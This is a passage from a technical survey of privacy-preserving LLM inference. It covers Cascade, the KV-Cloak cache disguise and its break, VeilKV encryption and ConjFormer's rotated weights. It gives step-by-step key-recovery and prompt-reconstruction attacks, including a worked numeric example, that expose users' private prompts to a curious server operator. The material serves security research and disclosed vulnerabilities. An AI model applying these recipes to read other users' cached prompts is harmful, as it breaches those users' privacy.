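*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) withholds part of the prompt from each machine instead of shuffling. It assumes that the model is open-weight, so every party can run it, and that the parties are honest but curious. Outside attention, a transformer processes each token separately, so each computing node can handle a subset of the tokens. Separate attention nodes each receive the queries for one subset and the keys and values for another, compute a partial result, and return it with the sums that the computing nodes need to assemble the exact softmax. The protocol uses no cryptography or approximations and runs up to 100 times faster than cryptographic alternatives.

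The security analysis begins with a stronger form of vocabulary matching. Suppose a node holds the hidden states of tokens 3, 5 and 10. It can try all combinations of the first three tokens until one reproduces h₃, then all pairs for tokens 4 and 5, then all combinations of the next five. This takes at most V³ + V² + V⁵ runs, and for Gemma 2 the last term is about 10²⁷. In general, the search takes roughly V^g runs, where g is the largest gap. The node cannot recover tokens after its last one this way, because none of its hidden states depends on them. Thomas and colleagues define a threshold ρ as the smallest gap that a given adversary cannot feasibly search, and suggest that ρ is at most 3 in practice. They assume in the attacker's favour that different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states.

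This establishes how much computation one exhaustive search takes, but not a lower bound for every attack. The count V^g treats all combinations of missing tokens as equally plausible, but real text is far more predictable. In the original attack, ranking candidates with a language model reduced the search to about 100 tokens per position. If ranking worked as well across a gap of three, the search would shrink from about 10¹⁶ runs to about a million. If a prompt begins with standard instructions that the node can guess, it can fill those gaps without searching.

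The evidence that Cascade resists other attacks is experimental. Thomas and colleagues tested it against two published methods that train a network to turn hidden states or output scores back into text, and report that it resists both. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), the conference paper that combines the attack and the defence, describes Cascade as secure against vocabulary matching and previous methods.

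If the computing nodes collude by pooling their subsets, every gap shrinks to one token and the original attack recovers the whole prompt in minutes. The user therefore needs operators who do not share data, and several nodes under one owner count as a single adversary. Even without collusion, each computing node can read its own tokens directly, because it starts from their embeddings, which are rows of a public table. In the paper's example prompt, "What is currently the most populated city in Spain?", one node learns the word "Spain". If the sensitive part of a prompt is a single name or diagnosis, the node that receives it can read it without an attack.

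## Shuffled and rotated caches: KV-Cloak

PermLLM, STIP and Centaur shuffle hidden states during computation. KV-Cloak combines shuffling with secret rotations to protect the key-value (KV) cache, where a server stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens between computations.

For each request, the cache holds two numbers, one for the key and one for the value, per token, layer, attention head and coordinate of that head (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*). For a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 128,000 tokens, this comes to about 40 GiB, which would fill a smaller data-centre GPU. Serving software therefore divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens, often 16, and moves blocks elsewhere when space runs out. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that copies them to ordinary memory,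 local disks and remote storage.

Operators also have a reason to keep caches after a request ends. Two requests that begin with the same text have identical caches for that text, so the server can compute that part once and reuse it. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) reports that in traffic from developers' programs at Alibaba Cloud, 97% of this reuse came from single-turn requests rather than continuing conversations. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) points out that when many machines share one store, a cache remains after the machine that wrote it is gone. Anyone who can read the store can read traces of many users' prompts.

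### Reading prompts from a plain cache

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a plaintext cache reveals, then introduces KV-Cloak. (The first author is not the Luo of the Centaur paper.) The paper considers a service that runs its model inside a TEE but keeps the cache outside, in plaintext, for speed. The adversary is the service provider, who has the cache and the model's weights but cannot see the activations inside the GPU.

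They tried three attacks. The first inverts the matrix that turns a token's embedding into its key or value, which works only in the first layer and only for some models. The second, the collision attack, works much like the vocabulary matching of Thomas and colleagues, but on cache entries instead of hidden states. The third feeds the stolen cache to the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The collision attack was the most effective. After the attackers tuned its threshold on their own inputs, it reconstructed prompts with an average ROUGE-L of at least 0.977 from the first, middle or last layer of every open-weight model whose exact weights they had.

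Adding noise for differential privacy at the conventional budgets of ε = 1 or 10 reduced a small Llama model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test to the level of guessing. Luo and colleagues therefore used ε = 10⁸ as their baseline, which is far too large to guarantee meaningful privacy. Even the much weaker noise at this setting damaged the models, and the collision attack still recovered much of the text.

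### How KV-Cloak disguises a block

Let K be the matrix of keys for one attention head and one block, with b rows (one per token) and d columns. Luo and colleagues start from the simple disguise SKM, where S and M are secret invertible matrices that mix the rows and columns of K. They reject it because an attacker who chooses inputs can solve for S and M. If two prompts give K₁ and K₂, the difference between their disguised matrices is S(K₁ − K₂)M. By choosing prompts for which K₁ − K₂ is close to a matrix with a single non-zero entry, the attacker can work out the columns of S and the rows of M one at a time.

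As a remedy, KV-Cloak shuffles the rows of each block with a fresh random permutation. This does not change the output of attention, which adds up contributions from all earlier tokens, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Word order still affects the output, but many current models encode it in the keys themselves with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. As long as keys and values undergo the same shuffle, the server can compute with the shuffled rows without storing the permutation.

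A block that contains the same token 16 times could still defeat the shuffle, since swapping equal rows changes nothing. Luo and colleagues recognised this and added a mask A. In the released code, the disguised form of a block of values V is

C = SP(VM + A).

Its parts are:

- M, a secret d × d matrix that rotates the coordinates of every value vector. KV-Cloak reuses it.
- A, a marker with positive numbers in one row and zeros in all the others. KV-Cloak reuses it too.
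- P, a b × b permutation matrix that shuffles the rows. KV-Cloak draws a new one for every block.
- S, a secret b × b orthogonal matrix that mixes the shuffled rows. KV-Cloak reuses it.

The marker's entries are several times as large as normal cache values. A legitimate server undoes S, finds the marked row by its large entries, subtracts the marker and undoes M. It can also fold M into the model's weights beforehand and skip the last step.

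The security claim depends on the permutation. Luo and colleagues call it a one-time pad and say that its b! possible orderings, where b is the number of tokens in a block, prevent attackers from "building stable algebraic relations across multiple queries". For 16-token blocks, b! is about 2 × 10¹³, or 44 bits. This is well short of the usual cryptographic target of 128 bits. It is also much less randomness than a real one-time pad would use, since a pad needs at least as many random bits as the data it hides. For 64-token blocks, b! is about 2²⁹⁶.

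In its designers' tests, KV-Cloak reduced ROUGE-L to nearly zero for all three attacks, and the collision attack with a tuned threshold failed too. But the designers had developed these attacks for plain caches, and none is designed to recover S, M and A from disguised blocks. Benchmark scores hardly changed. The disguise took about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with about 3,000 for AES, the standard encryption algorithm, in the same unoptimised test program. Computing the cache itself took about 3,400 milliseconds per gigabyte.

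### Counting distinguishable outputs

Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke KV-Cloak in November 2026. In *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), they argue that the number of permutations the scheme can draw matters less than the number of different outputs those permutations can produce for a prompt the attacker picks.

Group theory has a name for this set of outputs. The orbit of a matrix X under row permutations is the set of distinct matrices PX. The stabiliser of X is the set of permutations that leave X unchanged. Each member of the orbit arises from equally many permutations, namely as many as the stabiliser contains, so

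size of the orbit = b! / size of the stabiliser.

If X has groups of n₁, n₂, … identical rows, the stabiliser contains n₁!·n₂!·… permutations. For example, the stabiliser of the four-token block "the, the, cat, sat" contains 2! = 2 permutations, so the block has 4!/2! = 12 distinguishable orders. "The, the, the, cat" has four, and "the, the, the, the" has one.

To use this against KV-Cloak, an attacker needs a block whose rows are all identical. The attacker can get one from the first layer's values by repeating a single token throughout the prompt. In that layer, a token's value vector v depends only on the token and the model's weights, since attention has not yet mixed in any context, so every row of V is vᵀ. Keys are unsuitable because RoPE, which does not act on values, rotates them differently at each position.

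Write **1** for the column of b ones, so that V = **1**vᵀ. Shuffling leaves this matrix unchanged, PV = V, and the disguised block becomes

C = uwᵀ + SPA, where u = S**1** and w = Mᵀv.

The first term is the same for every permutation, so two permutations P and Q give the same output exactly when SPA = SQA. Because S is invertible, this happens exactly when PA = QA, meaning that both permutations move the marker to the same row. The marker can be moved to any of b rows, so there are exactly b distinct outputs.

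For b = 16, there are 16! = 20,922,789,888,000 permutations, or about 44 bits of randomness. The 15! ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² permutations that send the marker to the same row all produce the same output, so there are only 16!/15! = 16 distinct outputs, or four bits of randomness.

The count of 16! is accurate for a block of 16 different tokens. It describes how the scheme behaves on typical text but gives no bound for an input that an attacker chooses.

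### From sixteen outputs to the key

Few outputs alone would not reveal a prompt. The damage comes from the reused matrices, because the 16 outputs differ in a way that exposes them. Let s_j be column j of S and let a be the marker's non-zero row, written as a column. The outputs are

C_j = uwᵀ + s_j aᵀ, for j = 1, …, b.

Subtracting two of them cancels the data and leaves C_i − C_j = (s_i − s_j)aᵀ. Every row of this difference is a multiple of aᵀ, which gives the direction of a. Because s_i and s_j are columns of an orthogonal matrix, they are perpendicular and have length one, so s_i − s_j has length √2. The square root of the sum of the squared entries of C_i − C_j is therefore √2 times the length of a.

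A small case with b = d = 2 shows the remaining steps. Suppose that the repeated token has the value vector v = (1, 2), which the attacker computes from the public model, and that its two disguised blocks are

C₁ = [1.4, 2.6; 5.2, 1.8] and C₂ = [−2.8, −3.0; 4.6, 1.0],

with a semicolon between rows.

1. The difference C₁ − C₂ is [4.2, 5.6; 0.6, 0.8]. Both rows are multiples of (3, 4), and the size of the difference is √50 = √2 · 5. The marker is positive and has length 5, so a = (3, 4).
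2. Multiplying C₁ by a vector perpendicular to a removes the marker and leaves a multiple of u. With (0.8, −0.6), the result is (−0.44, 3.08). The length of u must be √b = √2, so u is (−0.2, 1.4) or its negative.
3. Since u is the sum of the columns of S, uᵀu = b and uᵀs₁ = 1, which gives wᵀ = (uᵀC₁ − aᵀ)/b. The two candidates for u yield w = (2, −1) and w = (−5, −3). A rotation preserves length, and only (2, −1) is as long as v, so the attacker keeps the first.
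4. Subtracting uwᵀ from C₁ leaves s₁aᵀ, and multiplying this by a and dividing by 25, the squared length of a, gives s₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The same step on C₂ gives s₂ = (−0.8, 0.6).
5. M turned (1, 2) into (2, −1), so it is a quarter turn.

In a real model, M consists of d/2 rotations of this kind, each acting on a different pair of coordinates, and the attacker solves for each angle separately. The attacker does not learn the order of S's columns, so the attack recovers the tokens of a block but not their positions.

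The designers added the marker because repeated tokens defeated the shuffle, but the marker exposes S. Without it, every block of one repeated token would look the same and reveal only the product uwᵀ. Removing the marker would not repair the scheme, because an attacker could place a single different token in each block, and that token's row would replace the marker in the same equations.

An attacker cannot choose where the marker lands and must submit repeated-token blocks until it has been in every row. This is the coupon collector's problem. The first block always shows a new output, the second does so with probability 15/16, and so on, until the last missing output appears with probability 1/16 per block. The expected number of blocks is

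16 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54.1,

which is about 866 tokens of the same word. In principle, 15 outputs would be enough, because the columns of S add up to u and the last one follows by subtraction. That would lower the expected number to about 38 blocks.

### Recovering real prompts

Yi and colleagues tested the attack on KV-Cloak's official code. They first varied the length of the repeated-token prompt over 100 random keys, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with two key-value heads. Calibration never succeeded with 512 tokens or fewer, but it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials with 1,024 tokens (64 blocks) and in all 100 with 2,048 (128 blocks). These results agree with the coupon calculation, in which the chance that a given head has an output missing is at most 16 · (15/16)⁶⁴ ≈ 26% after 64 blocks and at most 0.4% after 128. Both heads need a full set. The algebraic step succeeded whenever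 all the outputs had appeared. A complete calibration session took about a second on this model.

After calibration, the attacker can decode other people's blocks. For a target block C, the attacker guesses which column s_j carries the marker, subtracts s_j aᵀ, and undoes S and M. If the guess is right, each row of the result is some token's value vector, which the attacker looks up in a table computed from the public model. The attacker tries all 16 guesses and keeps the one whose rows best match the table.

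The main experiment covered eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them used 16-token blocks, and one also used blocks of 8 and 32, for thirteen configurations in total. The targets were 3,000 real user messages of 32 to 767 tokens from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Yi and colleagues calibrated once per configuration and protected every message twice, with fresh permutations each time. The attack recovered every token in every complete block of every message, a total of 116,571,072 when counting each head and each shuffle separately. It also recovered everything when KV-Cloak folded M into the model's weights, when it used an optional rescaling step (after the attackers had adapted the decoder), and when the caches came from a running instance of vLLM, a widely used serving engine.

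Replacing the key stopped the old calibration from working. On a subset of 602 messages, Yi and colleagues replaced S, M and a but kept the attacker's old estimates. Recovery fell from 100% to 0.412%, and a new calibration restored it to 100%. Replacing only S and a reduced recovery to 1.747%. The permutations had already been changing without preventing recovery, so the protection in this test came entirely from replacing the parts that KV-Cloak normally reuses.

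The attacker still has to put the tokens in order, but only within blocks of 16, because the order of the blocks is known. Yi and colleagues used a small language model to search for the most probable arrangement of each block, given the text already reconstructed. This search put only 28.6% of tokens in the right position and reproduced one of 602 messages exactly. The results were closer in meaning, averaging 0.947 on a standard sentence-similarity score where 1 means identical. However, randomly shuffling the tokens within each block already scored 0.817, so most of the similarity comes from having the right words in roughly the right place. A larger commercial model reproduced four messages exactly even though it received each entire message as one unordered list, which suggests that better language models would improve on the 28.6%.

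An attacker may not need to know the order of the tokens. In another experiment, Yi and colleagues wrote 100 artificial requests, each containing a password, card number, Social Security number, medical record number, name or address. The attacker knew the rest of the sentence and had a list of 100 candidates that included the right one. By comparing each candidate's tokens with the recovered ones, the attacker could identify the right value in 95 cases. In the other five, the right value tied with one alternative that had the same tokens in a different order, so picking between the two at random gives an expected accuracy of 97.5%. Guessing without the recovered tokens would give 1%. This task is easier than finding an unknown password, since real attackers rarely have a short list that is certain to contain it. It is more like working out which of a hospital's patients a doctor's request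 is about.

### Repeated tokens in PermLLM and other permutation code

Yi and colleagues ran the same kind of prompt through two other pieces of software. One was the code that Thomas and colleagues published for permuting tokens. The prompt was a start marker followed by one repeated token, so only the start marker's row could visibly move. Over 1,024 random permutations, the code produced exactly as many distinct outputs as there were tokens in a block, for blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. When Yi and colleagues also reshuffled the coordinates each time, all 128 outputs were different.

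The other was PermLLM, the protocol of Zheng and colleagues. It also shuffles the numbers within each row, so all 512 outputs drawn from it were different. After the attackers sorted the numbers within each row, only b arrangements remained. In blocks of four with less repetition, they found 12 and 24 arrangements, which match the orbit formula's values of 4!/2! and 4!.

These results show that the permutation counts overstate the randomness in both cases, but they do not break either scheme. The attack on KV-Cloak works because the 16 outputs reveal matrices that later protect someone else's data. A scheme with fresh permutations and no reused matrix has no such key to recover, and Yi and colleagues say that an attacker would need a different method to recover the secrets of each construction. In PermLLM, the party who sees the shuffled rows is also normally the user who wrote the prompt.

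### What the attack requires

The attacker must be able to read disguised blocks, both its own and the victim's. This is a strong requirement in general, but KV-Cloak is designed for this situation. Luo and colleagues assume an adversary with access to the cache and the model's weights. An operator of a storage pool who also has an ordinary user account could read both sets of blocks.

The attack also requires the attacker's and victim's prompts to pass through the same S, M and a. The released code draws these when it first runs and keeps them. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often an attacker and a victim would share a key in real deployments. Luo and colleagues mention efficient key rotation as future work against long-term attacks, but 2,048 tokens is a single request of moderate length, so rotating keys every day or every hour would leave the attacker plenty of time.

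The third condition is access to first-layer values. In deeper layers, a value vector depends on the preceding text as well as the token, so a simple table of tokens no longer works. The table also fails for models that add a position vector to the embedding. A scheme that stores the cache of every layer is still vulnerable, because an attacker can recover the tokens from the first layer alone.

Finally, the proof relies on M rotating coordinate pairs separately. Keys need this restriction because M has to be compatible with RoPE. Values don't, so the designers could have used an arbitrary rotation there. The last step of the proof would then fail, because one known vector before and after an arbitrary rotation of 64 coordinates does not determine the rotation. But an attacker who already has S and a can get a new w from one block of any other repeated token. Sixty-four such tokens with linearly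 independent value vectors would determine M, and this would take about a thousand more tokens.

Changing the entire key for every block would prevent calibration but would not give a worst-case guarantee. Multiplying by orthogonal matrices preserves a matrix's rank and its singular values, which measure how far its rows spread in different directions. A block that repeats one token has rank one, or at most two with the marker, while a block of 16 different tokens normally has a much higher rank. An attacker can therefore tell from a single disguised block which kind it is, without knowing the key, and this violates even guarantee (2).

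Ordinary text leaks in the same way. Yi and colleagues disguised the first block of each of 602 messages with a variant that rotates rows and columns and rescales rows. They then tried to pick it out from 99 random token sequences by comparing spectra (the squared singular values). Without calibration, they succeeded for 258 messages on a Qwen model and 402 on a Llama model, while guessing would succeed for about six. A proof for a scheme of this type would have to bound how much such invariants reveal for the worst pair of prompts, and that amount does not depend on the number of permutations.

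### Encrypting the stored blocks

On 3 November 2026, Yi and colleagues sent KV-Cloak's developers a detailed report. The developers confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November and offered to coordinate the timing of its disclosure.

Yi and colleagues propose VeilKV as a replacement. It treats a cache block as a string of bytes and encrypts it with AES. It also attaches an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any alteration, and a trusted component checks the tag before decrypting the block. When requests share a public beginning, such as a system prompt, VeilKV stores that part once. It ties everything after that part to one owner, one request and one version of the key, and it never reuses a request's identifier. Repeated tokens give an attacker no advantage, because AES in the mode VeilKV uses masks each block with a fresh pseudorandom string that does not depend on the data.

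KV-Cloak protects the cache less well than ordinary encryption, and speed is nearly its only advantage. A trusted server removes S, the marker and usually M before it uses the cache, so no untrusted machine has to compute on the disguised version. The disguise therefore only has to protect data in storage or in transit, which ordinary encryption already does.

In tests on two small models, VeilKV restored every cache byte for byte and rejected all 493,640 attempts to alter, truncate or misattribute stored data. KV-Cloak was less exact than its benchmark scores suggest. Yi and colleagues checked whether its next-token scores matched those of an unprotected model within a set tolerance. In a common 16-bit number format, about 1% of the checks passed, whether or not they had refreshed the key.

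The price of encryption is time. On Llama-3.1-8B with 16-token blocks, the median times in milliseconds were:

| Operation | KV-Cloak, all lengths | VeilKV, 32–63 tokens | VeilKV, 512–767 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a cache | 32–33 | 103 | 555 |
| Restoring a cache | 50–52 | 37 | 494 |

For the longest messages, VeilKV's protection takes roughly three to four seconds per gigabyte, close to the AES figure that led Luo and colleagues to reject encryption. Much of the delay comes from moving data between the GPU and the CPU, where VeilKV encrypts it, whereas KV-Cloak runs entirely on the GPU. VeilKV is also a prototype. It simulates the hardware that would release its keys and assumes that nobody can reset its record of used identifiers to an earlier state.

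## Rotated embeddings and weights: ConjFormer

A ConjFormer server never removes the disguise from the data it computes on, whereas a server that uses KV-Cloak removes most of it before computing on a cache. *Privacy from Symmetry*, by Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, introduced ConjFormer in June 2026. The client looks up the prompt's embeddings on its own device, rotates them with a secret matrix U and sends only the rotated vectors. The server runs every layer of the transformer on them and returns the last hidden state, still rotated. The client undoes the rotation and works out the next token itself.

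U is an orthogonal matrix (UᵀU = I), so it leaves the length of every vector unchanged. STIP's permutation matrices are orthogonal too, but a general rotation also changes the individual numbers, so an attacker can no longer sort them and look for a match. There are infinitely many possible keys, and choosing one for Llama 3.2 1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, means choosing about 2.1 million independent numbers.

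The base model is open-weight and the server is honest but curious. Before the first session, the client fine-tunes the model on its own data, disguises the layers and uploads them. It keeps the fine-tuned embedding table and output layer to itself.

### Rotating the weights to match

Yukhimchuk and colleagues write the output of a linear layer as XWᵀ instead of XW. The server receives XUᵀ in place of X, so the client picks a second orthogonal matrix O and uploads OWUᵀ in place of W. The server then computes

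(XUᵀ)(OWUᵀ)ᵀ = XUᵀUWᵀOᵀ = XWᵀOᵀ,

which is the correct output rotated by O. The client chooses O to suit the next step:

- Queries and keys share one O in each block of the transformer, so it cancels in the attention scores: (QOᵀ)(KOᵀ)ᵀ = QKᵀ. This O rotates each attention head separately.
- Values have a rotation R of their own. The linear layer after attention undoes R and restores the rotation U.
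- The feed-forward step after attention has two linear layers with a non-linear function between them, so the client uses a permutation P there.

U has to be the same in every block, because each block adds its output to its input and both must have the same rotation. *SliceGPT* (2024), which compresses models by rotating them and deleting coordinates, uses a different rotation per block, but it needs an extra matrix to convert each rotation into the next. An untrusted server with those matrices could convert every block back to the first rotation, so using different rotations would hide no more than using one.

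Normalisation has to change because GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean, and rotation changes the mean. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1). A quarter turn takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and subtracting the mean then gives (−2, 2), which is twice as long. A random rotation almost never commutes with mean subtraction. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), an orthogonal matrix does so exactly when it maps the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative.

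ConjFormer uses RMSNorm instead, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, a quantity that depends only on the vector's length. In a 64-dimensional test in *KroQuant* (2026), rotating, normalising and rotating back changed the result by up to 0.92 with layer normalisation and by less than 0.000002 with RMSNorm. Llama already uses RMSNorm, but with a learned gain for each coordinate. ConjFormer replaces these gains with a single number. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models so that they can run in 4-bit precision, avoids this replacement by multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weights.

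Because Llama uses RoPE, O must also commute with every rotation that RoPE applies to a pair of coordinates. Yukhimchuk and colleagues therefore build O from separate rotations of the same pairs, as KV-Cloak does with its M. In a head of width 64, O then has only 32 secret angles, compared with 2,016 free parameters for a general orthogonal matrix. This construction also lets the server see the true length of every coordinate pair in the queries and keys.

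### What every rotation leaves visible

Yukhimchuk and colleagues list four invariants that the server can still observe: vector lengths, distances between vectors, repeated tokens and attention scores. The lengths and distances can be computed from XXᵀ, which rotation leaves unchanged. The server can see repeated tokens because a token's embedding in a model like Llama does not depend on its position, so the client sends the same rotated vector each time the token occurs.

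Length alone can identify a token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with public embeddings: "yes" at (2, 1), "no" at (3, 1) and "maybe" at (2, 3). The client wants to send "yes" and draws a rotation U with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the server receives (0.4, 2.2). If the server looks for the embedding with the most similar direction, it finds cosines of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.92 and wrongly picks "maybe". But the squared length of (0.4, 2.2) is 0.16 + 4.84 = 5, which matches only "yes", since the three embeddings have squared lengths of 5, 10 and 13. The server doesn't need to know U, and the attack works under every key because rotation preserves length.

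If the vocabulary also had "perhaps" at (1, 2), it would have the same length as "yes". A second token in the prompt, such as "no", could then be used to tell them apart, since "no" is at distance 1 from "yes" and √5 from "perhaps".

When U is uniformly random, the rotated embeddings reveal only XXᵀ. For this first message, guarantee (2) holds perfectly if two prompts have the same XXᵀ, because their messages have the same distribution. Otherwise it fails completely, because the two prompts can never produce the same message. Different prompts from a real embedding table will almost never have the same XXᵀ, so an attacker who knows the table can in principle tell almost any two apart.

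### Recovery with and without the rotation

When Yukhimchuk and colleagues left the public embedding table unchanged, an attack that matches embeddings by length recovered close to 100% of tokens. After they fine-tuned the table, the same attack recovered 0.0% on all four models they tested, even with 100 guesses per token. Rotation does not change lengths, so the protection against this attack comes entirely from fine-tuning a table that the server never sees.

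The four models were GPT-2 in three sizes and Llama 3.2 1B, all fine-tuned on abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. For comparison, Yukhimchuk and colleagues attacked unrotated models by nearest-neighbour inversion, which matches each vector to the entry in the public embedding table that is closest in direction. Against ConjFormer, they used two attacks that first estimate U from the weights. Both rely on the fine-tuned weights W̃ staying close to the public weights W.

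The first is the Procrustes attack. If an attacker has two matrices A and B with B ≈ AUᵀ, the singular value decomposition BᵀA = LΣRᵀ directly gives the best-fitting rotation, U = LRᵀ. Here the attacker has W and OW̃Uᵀ but knows neither O nor U. The attack starts with the identity matrix for both, solves for O with U fixed, then for U with O fixed, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each block has a different O, so the attack uses only one block's query and key matrices.

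The Gram-matrix attack removes O by multiplying the disguised key and query matrices together:

(OW̃_K Uᵀ)ᵀ(OW̃_Q Uᵀ) = U W̃_KᵀW̃_Q Uᵀ.

The attacker computes this product for every block and uses gradient descent to find the one U that best fits them all. The table gives the share of tokens recovered, where "top 10" means the right token was among the attacker's ten best guesses.

| Model | Nearest neighbour, no rotation, top 10 | Procrustes, top 10 | Gram, top 1 | Gram, top 10 | Gram, top 100 |
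|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

Yukhimchuk and colleagues summarise this as a fall from over 35% to at most 1.3% in the top 10. The 35% figure applies only to GPT-2. An unchanged public table allows perfect recovery by nearest-neighbour inversion, but on Llama, fine-tuning alone had already reduced recovery to 16.8%.

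The remaining recovery, which they also call near-random, is low but above chance on GPT-2 Medium. The Gram attack reached 5.5% there, while 100 random guesses from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would succeed 0.2% of the time. On Llama, the attack's top-1 and top-10 rates were equal, which random guessing would not produce. However, each run tested only 128 tokens, so one recovered token adds about 0.8 percentage points to the recovery rate.

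ConjFormer lost little quality compared with the ordinary models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. After fine-tuning, ConjFormer's perplexity was between 1.0% lower and 0.4% higher than theirs. When Yukhimchuk and colleagues pretrained both versions from scratch, ConjFormer's was 0.1% to 2.0% higher.

These comparisons don't show how much general ability the models may have lost in fine-tuning. Yukhimchuk and colleagues chose a high learning rate for fine-tuning, more than three times the peak rate in pretraining, to move the weights far enough from the public ones to weaken the attacks. They fine-tuned the ordinary models the same way and reported scores after fine-tuning only for medical abstracts.

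### A proof of function and tests of secrecy

Yukhimchuk and colleagues prove that, given the rotated input XUᵀ, each disguised block produces exactly the original block's output, rotated by U. This proves correctness but not secrecy, since it also holds when U is the identity matrix, which hides nothing. They have no theorem about secrecy, and they say that token recovery remains possible in the information-theoretic sense. Their evidence for secrecy is that particular attacks failed.

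Those attacks did not use all the information available to the server. The Procrustes attack searched all orthogonal matrices for O, although the real O acts within heads, and in Llama only on pairs of coordinates. The Gram attack used one product per block, but O also cancels within each head. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so an attacker could fit U to 144 products instead of 12.

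The first feed-forward matrix may be even more exposed. Its disguised form is PᵀW̃Uᵀ, whose rows have the same lengths as those of W̃ but in a different order. An attacker who matched enough of these rows to the public ones could find U in a single Procrustes step. Lin and colleagues consider an attack on AloePri that also uses a feed-forward matrix to exploit statistical invariants.

It is also unclear how well fine-tuning hides a rotation. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, detect copied models by computing the orthogonal matrix that best maps one model's embedding table to another's. When they added random noise as large as the weights to Llama-3.2-3B's embedding table, the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about the level of guessing, but the matrix they recovered still scored 0.99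 out of 1 for agreement with the true one. They argue that ordinary training hardly disturbs the rotation either, because rotating the whole model leaves its training loss unchanged and the gradient therefore has no component in that direction.

This method relies mainly on the embedding table, which ConjFormer withholds, but another of Zhang and Goldstein's experiments suggests a way around that. They discarded the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained a new one from scratch, with a different tokenizer, while the other layers continued training from their old weights. After 4.8 billion tokens, all 896 coordinates of the new table matched those of the old one. A ConjFormer server holds the rotated layers, so it could train a table for them on public text and compare the client's vectors with it. This attack might fail, because identifying single tokens is harder than matching coordinates,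 and Yukhimchuk and colleagues did not test it.

### One key for many prompts

Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that key reuse or known plaintext may enable stronger attacks than the ones they evaluated. They add that anyone who obtains a key can read all the sessions it protected.

For a model like Llama, a server that knows the text of one prompt can recognise its tokens in every other prompt under the same key, without finding the key. It only has to record which rotated vector stands for each token. An attacker who gets the client to process a list of the whole vocabulary obtains a complete codebook. Even without known text, the server can treat the rotated vectors as a substitution cipher and attack it with frequency counts.

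Attention scores help the server solve this cipher. The server can run any vector it has received as a one-token prompt and record the score in every head of every layer as a fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't depend on the secret rotations, so the server can keep collecting statistics when the client changes the rotations. Yukhimchuk and colleagues found that further fine-tuning changes the fingerprints and makes matching them to old ones much less accurate.

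Changing the rotations without further fine-tuning would not invalidate the codebook. The old and new uploads would come from the same W̃, so the rows of the first feed-forward matrix would have the same lengths in both. If no two rows of that matrix are equally long, the server can match each old row to its new version by length. From 2,048 linearly independent pairs, it can then compute the matrix that converts vectors under the old U into vectors under the new one. To invalidate the codebook, the client has to fine-tune the model again and upload all its layers, which take up about two gigabytes for Llama 3.2 1B at 16-bit precision.

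### Rotated records in data mining

Data mining researchers studied the same technique twenty years earlier. A hospital or census office would multiply its records by a secret orthogonal matrix and publish the result. This preserves the distances between records, so others could group similar records and get exactly the same groups as from the originals.

*An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, 2006) considers an attacker who knows some original records and their rotated versions. As with any secret matrix, n linearly independent pairs in n dimensions are enough to recover everything exactly. For ConjFormer with an unchanged public table, this would take 2,048 known tokens on Llama 3.2 1B. With fewer pairs, the attacker is uncertain only about the part of a record perpendicular to all the known records.

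*Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) drops the assumption that the attacker knows which rotated record belongs to which original. The attacker instead matches them by comparing lengths and distances. The paper tests the attack on 18,668 records, each made up of 16 numbers describing an image of a letter. An attacker who knew four records had a more than 80% chance of estimating another with less than 7% error. This figure applies to the most exposed record, which the attacker chooses, and not to a typical one. An average over all the records would hide that exposure.

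Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows none of the private records but has a sample from the same population. Most data vary more in some directions than in others, and these principal directions rotate with the data. The attacker computes the directions in the sample and in the published data and lines them up. Using three attributes from a census database and a sample 5% as large as the private data, they reconstructed the records closely. Each of the n directions can point either way, so their method tries all 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which is impossible for n = 2,048.

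*Mitigating the ICA Attack against Rotation Based Transformation for Privacy Preserving Clustering* (Mohaisen and Hong, 2009) discusses a related attack based on independent component analysis (ICA), a technique for separating mixed signals. Mohaisen and Hong explain that the attack is powerful because a known fraction of the data carries information about the distribution of the whole.

The sample attack fails on data from a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotation does not change this distribution, so the attacker cannot find the rotation by aligning the distribution of rotated samples with that of unrotated ones.

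### What the server knows beforehand

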